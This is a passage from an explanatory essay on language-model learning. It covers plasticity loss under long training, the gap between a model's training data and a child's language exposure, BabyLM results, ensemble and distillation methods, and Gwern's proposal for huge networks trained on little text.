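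Overtrained models are also a poor analogy for adults who struggle to learn. Rofin and colleagues argue that these models change too easily, and so lose old abilities while they learn new ones. However, the lower scores for following instructions suggest that the models also lose some ability to learn, since the fine-tuning was meant to teach them that skill.

Developers can reduce the damage without changing the architecture. Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate at which the model still learns the new task. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that moving gradually from pretraining to fine-tuning also helps, as does continuing to mix in some of the original text.

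### Whether size prevents the decline

Springer and colleagues found no overtraining in 7-billion-parameter models after up to 3 trillion tokens. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge tested whether making a model larger prevents the decline in its ability to learn or only delays it. They trained transformers with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, including English, Chinese and French, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell.

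At first, most of the models learned Vietnamese faster as training went on, because the other languages had taught them something useful. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The smallest started to decline after the first cycle and one with 83 million parameters after the seventh. The point of decline roughly followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters (leaving out those that represent the vocabulary) and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. For a model with a billion parameters, this gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For one with 7 billion, it gives about 9 trillion. Both figures fit what Springer and colleagues saw, but they lie far outside the range of sizes in the experiment.

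If the formula holds, the decline should not affect models trained on the 20 or so tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla results recommend. It would begin at about 1,800 tokens per parameter in the smaller of these two models and 1,300 in the larger, and the ratio falls by only a third for each tenfold increase in size. Small models with very long training are more likely to be affected, such as Meta's Llama-3-8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. But T marks only the point where learning stops getting faster, and the slowdown after it was fairly small.

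The cause is also unclear. Three smaller models declined even when the researchers mixed all eight languages, so the decline does not require sudden changes of task. In a 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, but in the 12-million-parameter model, which declined more severely, the number of inactive units did not keep increasing.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, found a decline earlier than the formula predicts. They continued training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on text that included 130 paragraphs about invented people and things. Copies saved late in pretraining learned fewer of the invented facts and forgot more of what they had known. Copies from about halfway gave the best results overall. The late copies relied on a narrower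 set of units, and strengthening the little-used ones helped but did not bring them up to the level of the halfway copies. Learning rates may explain the earlier decline. The late copies came from the stage with the lowest rates, as in Springer and colleagues' main experiment, whereas Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the rate constant after a short warm-up.

Better pretraining can preserve some of a model's ability to learn. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), models of up to 4 billion parameters learned better during fine-tuning if they had been pretrained with stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters at each step. In one case, the setting that gave the best results after fine-tuning gave a worse loss before it. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss perform equally well, but such models may still differ in how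 well they learn afterwards.

None of these plasticity experiments used a model near the size of today's leading systems. They make it plausible that such models would also eventually lose some of their ability to learn, but they don't show that any has.

### Learning after release

Most language models are released with their parameters frozen, so they don't go on learning as an adult does. Dohare and colleagues note that when developers have a large amount of new data to add, they usually discard the old network and train another on the old and new data together.

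A released model can still learn from its prompt, and larger models are usually better at this. Wen, Wu and colleagues tested this with misleading examples in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026). One prompt gave three sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, then asked for 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4, while one that does the arithmetic answers 8. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 followed such patterns less often than the 7-billion-parameter version, which failed on some tasks throughout training.

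Longer training did not bring steady improvement, though. On one test of this kind, the larger model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary tests hardly changed. Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods and shallow habits compete for limited space in the network, and that the most recent data affects which of them the model uses.

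These swings carried over to later training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, a copy of the model saved after 4.5 trillion tokens of pretraining scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while one saved after 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. The earlier copy also beat the final one. More pretraining can therefore leave a model worse at applying what it learns next, but this ability rises and falls irregularly instead of declining slowly as human fluid ability does.

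### Where the analogy breaks

Language learning allows a more direct comparison with people. Adults usually find a second language harder to learn than children do, but they rarely forget their first. Children can forget theirs. Korean-born adoptees in France no longer recognised Korean, though some had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024), Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues trained small transformers on German or Finnish and then on English, with 600 million tokens of each. These models learned English at least as well as models trained on both languages from the start. When English came first and then stopped, the models forgot almost all of it. Human adults usually show the opposite pattern, learning a second language less well than children do but retaining their first. The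 models behaved more like people only when the researchers penalized changes to parameters that mattered to the first language. They then kept more of that language and learned the second less well.

The early blur may have done lasting harm because it removed detail that the image classifiers needed later, whereas a first language shares useful structure with a second. The language models also may not have trained long enough for their ability to learn to decline. Even in the longest version of the experiment, they processed about 29 billion tokens of the first language, while Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' 83-million-parameter model kept improving for about 280 billion tokens.

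The analogy with people holds in that early experience can matter more than later experience, and very long training can make a network harder to teach. But the cause is different. A network's ability to learn rises and falls while its architecture stays the same, so architecture alone cannot determine that ability. Developers can also delay the decline with a larger network, prevent it in some cases with a different training method, or avoid it by starting again with more data, although a person cannot start again.

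## Training models on as little text as a child hears

A person cannot start again, but hardly needs to, because people learn from so little data. If intelligence means learning efficiently, as Chollet defines it, this efficiency is the sceptics' best evidence. A child becomes generally intelligent on a tiny fraction of a language model's text, so models must lack something other than text, though it need not be a new architecture.

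### The size of the gap

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words by the age of 18, which Patel rounds to 200 million. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If we take 10 to 100 trillion, they use 50,000 to 500,000 times as much text as a person. (A token is slightly shorter than a word, but at this scale the difference hardly matters.)

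The true ratio may be larger. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites a common assumption that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, which would total 36 to 126 million by age 18.

However, a leading model and a person end up with very different abilities. The model learns law, medicine and dozens of languages, and nobody knows how little text it would need just to match an ordinary 18-year-old. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, 1,500 times Patel's figure for a person, and still solved none of Chollet's puzzles. Matching a person with the methods of 2020 would therefore probably have taken at least 1,500 times as much text.

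Patel also points to skills that people and models learn later, when both already know a great deal. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not taught AI systems to do complex, open-ended work with one. For office skills such as polishing a document, AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples. A model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. These differences are harder to explain by the breadth of what models know. But companies spread the cost of training over billions of conversations, so they may pay for far more practice than a model needs.

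### Evolution, the senses and the size of the brain

Patel thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings for learning and good loss functions, the measures of error that the brain works to reduce, than to have pretrained the brain as we pretrain a model. Patel argues that the human genome is too small to hold a trained network. It takes up about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes.

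That is a good argument against the idea that babies are born with the equivalent of trillions of tokens of knowledge. But evolution may still have contributed a lot, because a short program can specify a very good learner. The code that defines and trains a language model is also tiny compared with the model's finished parameters. If evolution supplied a better learner, that supports the sceptics' view that more data is not what models need. It supports premise 3 only if the improvement is in the brain's architecture rather than its learning rule or loss functions.

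Sight, hearing and touch might also make up the difference. Patel estimates that including them would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would remove most of the gap. But people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Gwern adds that most sensory input is repetitive and predictable, such as the view of someone sitting in a room looking at a screen, so counting raw signals greatly exaggerates how much a person can learn from them. These replies are persuasive but not conclusive. Blind people still hear and touch, and deaf people still see, so the senses together could add a lot even if no single one is essential.

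The brain is also much bigger than any language model. Patel compares its roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, with about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. Larger networks need less text, but under the Chinchilla formula even unlimited parameters would cut the text needed by less than a factor of ten.

Even that may be too optimistic. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained networks of five sizes on four small collections of text, going through each one many times. Extra parameters helped less when text was scarcer, which the Chinchilla formula does not account for.

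### The BabyLM challenges

Since 2023, the annual BabyLM competition has asked researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, explain that children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13, when they have already mastered their native language. The organisers supply speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles, everyday conversation and simple encyclopedia articles, but since 2024 teams have been free to assemble their own text within the limit.

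Three of the main tests cover different abilities:

- BLiMP tests grammar with pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The model should give the correct one a higher probability.
- GLUE tests understanding, for instance by asking whether one sentence follows from another. Developers fine-tune the model on each task first.
- EWoK tests everyday knowledge of the world.

GPT-BERT won both text-only tracks in 2024 by combining two kinds of prediction. Models such as GPT predict each token from the ones before it, while models such as BERT predict hidden tokens from those on both sides. To fill the gap in "The cat ___ on the mat", GPT would use only "The cat", while BERT could also use "on the mat".

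GPT normally makes its prediction at the position before the missing token, while BERT makes it at the missing token itself. The winning team moved BERT's predictions back by one position so that a single network could learn from both methods with the same parameters. About one causal (GPT-style) example for every seven masked (BERT-style) ones worked well.

| Test | GPT-BERT, 100 million words | GPT-BERT, 10 million words | Best baseline, 100 million words |
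|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 86.1 | 81.2 | 69.2 |
| GLUE (understanding) | 81.5 | 76.5 | 68.4 |
| EWoK (world knowledge) | 58.4 | 54.6 | 51.9 |

GPT-BERT, a transformer that learns by predicting tokens, came within 2.5 points of people on grammar. This result counts against the claim in *AI Learning Efficiency* that such systems cannot learn a language from only millions of tokens, at least for judging grammar.

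The gap also appears in other abilities. Most entries scored little above 50% on EWoK, the score expected from guessing. Hu and colleagues suggest that the training text may not contain the necessary knowledge, or that current architectures learn grammar more easily than facts about objects and people. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) also describes a test of whether models notice when a speaker breaks the usual rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

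With so little training text, the models also could not learn reliably from their prompts, although the organisers had hoped that prompting could replace fine-tuning. This is further evidence that data can supply an ability to learn, contrary to premise 1. Children are more efficient, since they can pick up a new game from a few examples after hearing no more words than these models were trained on.

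### Teaching models the way children learn

If children learn efficiently because of how adults teach them, models might benefit from being taught in a similar way. Many teams have tried a curriculum, which usually moves from simple text to harder text. It was the most popular approach in both 2024 and 2025, but it never did especially well.

Hu and colleagues estimated how much each approach had changed the average score in 2024. New training objectives added 4.5 points, newly assembled datasets 4.8 and architectural changes 3.5. Curricula seemed to lower the score by 3.6 points, though chance could just about explain that result. Building in assumptions from linguistics lowered it by 7.3. The teams chose their own approaches, so some of these differences may reflect the teams' skill.

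In experiments with French and English, *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) found that training on speech to children improved grammatical judgements when a model learned only one language, while training on Wikipedia consistently gave better results on tasks about meaning.

Adding images has not helped so far. No entry that combined images with text beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and neither did the only such entry in 2025. Charpentier and colleagues think the image data they supplied may have limited the teams' results, so this is weak evidence about whether images can help.

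In 2025, the organisers added a track in which a model could learn from a teacher. In the winning design, a small model continued a story, a larger model scored the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity, and reinforcement learning used the scores to adjust the small model. The small model averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best model that learned from text alone.

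More computation raised scores in 2024, when the best teams tended to make many passes over their text. In 2025, the organisers limited training to ten passes, partly because no child hears the same words dozens of times. The link between computation and score then disappeared in the text-only tracks. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that teams can still use more computation under these rules, by using larger networks or running the same layers repeatedly. Much of the 2024 improvement therefore probably came from repeating the text.

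Progress since then has been modest. In 2025, the winner on language tasks in the 100-million-word track scored 58.4, but versions of GPT-BERT that the organisers retrained under the new limit reached 63.0. In the smaller track, a model whose training focused on the words it predicted worst beat GPT-BERT by 58.3 to 57.3.

A method can help one network much more than another. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) let models learn how to divide words into tokens instead of fixing the division beforehand. With 100 million words of training text, this raised the average score of a BERT-style network from 49.4 to 53.7, but that of a GPT-style network only from 50.6 to 50.8. Guessing would score 42.9. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate Chinese competition with a limit of 102 million words. The winning team also trained its model to predict pinyin,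 the spelling of Chinese pronunciation in Latin letters.

### Learning more from the same text

BabyLM's limit on repetition rules out one of the simplest ways to train on less data, which is to use far more computation on each word. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examined how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens of web text if computation were unlimited.

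With ordinary settings, networks that had too many parameters or made too many passes over the text memorised it, and their loss on new text rose. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters' values, fixed this. The largest networks needed about 30 times the usual amount, and larger networks then did better at every size tested. From a curve fitted to these results, Kim and colleagues estimated that a single network of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.43.

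Several small networks did better together. To build an ensemble, developers train networks separately from different random starting points and average their predictions. Suppose one network assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 to the correct tokens in two sentences, and another assigns 0.1 and 0.8. Each network has an average loss of 1.26. Averaging their predictions gives each correct token a probability of 0.45, for a loss of 0.80. An ensemble gains most when its networks make different mistakes.

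Together, three networks of 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for one network of any size. Kim and colleagues then combined all these methods and extended the curves to an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size. The usual approach would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the projected loss, even with unlimited compute.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so they also trained one 300-million-parameter network to imitate an ensemble of eight. This method, distillation, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single network of that size, and the imitator also beat 3.43. A small network of the same design could evidently hold the better solution, though ordinary training on that text had not found it. This is strong evidence against the strict form of premise 3, at least for predicting text.

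Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open competition based on the same idea. Entrants train on 100 million tokens, and the lowest loss wins. In March 2026, the company announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data.

Not all of that saving came from better training. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, list the losses that the standard model reaches with different amounts of text, so we can convert the competition's records into savings:

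| Entry | Loss | Saving in text |
|---|---|---|
| One large transformer with strong regularisation | 3.402 | 3.9× |
| Eight of these together | 3.264 | 5.2× |
| March record, after changes to both training and network | 3.045 | 10× |

Regularisation means methods, such as weight decay, that discourage memorising. The later steps included longer training and distillation. They also changed the network by adding connections between distant layers, putting adjustable gates on the attention mechanism and using some layers repeatedly. Without the network changes, the saving was about fivefold, which is close to Kim and colleagues' figure, although they compared their method with a stronger baseline that already trained on the same text repeatedly.

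Mandal and colleagues have since raised the gain in data efficiency to a factor of 12.9. Their method repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate during a run and saves a copy of the network at each low point. Each new copy learns partly from the predictions of the one before, and the copies together form the ensemble. On three sets of fairly easy questions, the ensemble's average score matched that of a standard model trained on 16 times as much text. The gain therefore extends beyond loss, but it falls far short of the full range of a child's abilities.

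Xu and colleagues improved ordinary transformers without changing the architecture. They trained the models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, and had them predict the next token both times. The models performed about as well as if they had been trained the usual way on 1.3 times as much text.

They also tested a claim that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens, make better use of scarce text than standard models do. With ordinary weight decay, a diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and a standard one 3.88. Strong weight decay lowered these losses to 3.48 and 3.42, respectively. Most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had come from poor settings for the standard model, and the same may be true of other methods that seem to learn more from the same data.

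### How much of the gap remains

The most optimistic calculation multiplies every saving: 12.9 times from Mandal and colleagues, 1.3 times from Xu and colleagues and 10 times from larger models, or about 170 times in all. That would shrink the gap from 50,000–500,000-fold to about 300–3,000-fold.

But the savings overlap. Mandal and colleagues use very large networks for the amount of text, so their result probably already includes most of the saving from larger models. Hiding tokens discourages memorising, as strong weight decay and ensembles also do, and nobody has shown that it would improve their result by the full factor of 1.3. If we count only the 12.9, the remaining gap is a factor of between 3,900 and 39,000. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold saving counts equally, researchers have closed only about a fifth to a quarter of the original gap.

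It is also uncertain whether the savings would hold in a model trained on trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues expect theirs to persist with more text, but that is an extrapolation. These experiments are more informative about learning at a child's scale, because a child hears roughly 100 million tokens.

### What could explain the rest

A better architecture could close some of the remaining gap. The largest well-measured improvement, from the LSTM to the transformer, cut the text needed by very roughly a factor of 5.4. Closing a 3,900-fold gap would take about five more improvements of that size. A single future design might achieve more, particularly if its advantage grew with scale as the transformer's did. But BabyLM has shown little sign of such a design so far. In 2024, no basic type of network had a statistically significant advantage, and the best recurrent networks did about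 as well as many transformers.

Gwern doubts that the brain has a uniquely good design. Neuroscientists increasingly describe the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, and searches for major new mutations behind human intelligence have failed. Birds such as ravens behave very intelligently with small brains, which would be odd if primates had a near-perfect architecture. However, the comparison with other primates shows only that humans did not need a new design, and the design all primates share could still differ greatly from a transformer.

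The brain might instead use a better learning rule. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error. Neuroscientists have proposed many rules that a brain could more realistically use, but Gwern notes that none has clearly outperformed backpropagation. Language models can memorise a page after one pass, which very few people can do. This is evidence against the idea that they absorb too little from each example, although memorising the details of a text is different from finding the general pattern behind it.

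Different training objectives have the best experimental support, because they produced many of the gains at BabyLM and the smaller saving that Xu and colleagues found. They also fit Patel's suggestion that evolution found good loss functions. But every measured gain is small compared with the gap between models and children, and the brain may have many objectives that nobody has identified.

People also choose much of their own experience, which could greatly reduce the data they need. For example, ten well-chosen questions such as "Is it higher than 500?" are enough to find a hidden number between 1 and 1,000, while random questions would usually take many more. Gwern objects that children do not choose nearly this well, since they watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game largely at random. The disappointing results from BabyLM's interactive track do not settle whether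 choosing helps, because a model graded on its stories cannot freely choose what to investigate.

### Gwern's proposal

Gwern's own explanation is that brains are enormous for the amount they experience. It builds on experiments with "grokking", in which a small network first memorises a set of arithmetic problems and does badly on new ones. After much more training, it sometimes finds a general method that works on both sets. Gwern suggests that human brains do something similar on a huge scale, while language models settle early into a mixture of memorised facts and shortcuts.

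The proposed network would have at least 10 trillion parameters, and perhaps more than 100 trillion, but train on only about 100 million words. Developers would filter the text heavily for quality and variety. The learning rate would repeatedly rise to very high levels and fall again, to move the network away from solutions that depend on memorising. The network would remember little of its training text.

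Gwern argues that this would explain several odd facts about people. We forget most of what we read, lose nearly all memories of early childhood and develop in spurts. Some people with extraordinary memories have trouble with abstract ideas, as we would expect if memorising too much got in the way of finding general rules. These parallels are suggestive, but each has other possible explanations.

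Training a model with 100 trillion parameters on one pass over 100 million tokens would take 6 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is about a tenth of what Chinchilla's training took. Storing and updating so many parameters would be harder than doing the computation.

Recent experiments support parts of the plan. Kim and colleagues and the Slowrun entrants reduced the data they needed by using unusually large networks, strong regularisation and many passes over the data, and Mandal and colleagues also raised and lowered the learning rate. Other results are less encouraging. Kim and colleagues' curve for a single network levels off at a loss that three small networks can beat. Mandal and colleagues found that in very long runs, the later copies of a network individually got worse, with no sign of a sudden shift to a better solution.

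None of these experiments came close to the conditions Gwern describes. The Slowrun networks had fewer than 30 parameters per token of text, while Gwern's would have around 100,000 or more. But a theory that predicts bad results until late in training is hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that a failed run was too short or its network was too small.

Gwern therefore suggests a cheaper test with small networks and arithmetic. Researchers would measure performance on only the hardest 0.1% of problems, where memorised answers and approximations fail. If the theory is right, the new kind of training should reduce errors on those problems faster than ordinary training does, even if it does worse on average at first. Researchers could then look inside the network to check whether it had learned a real method of arithmetic.
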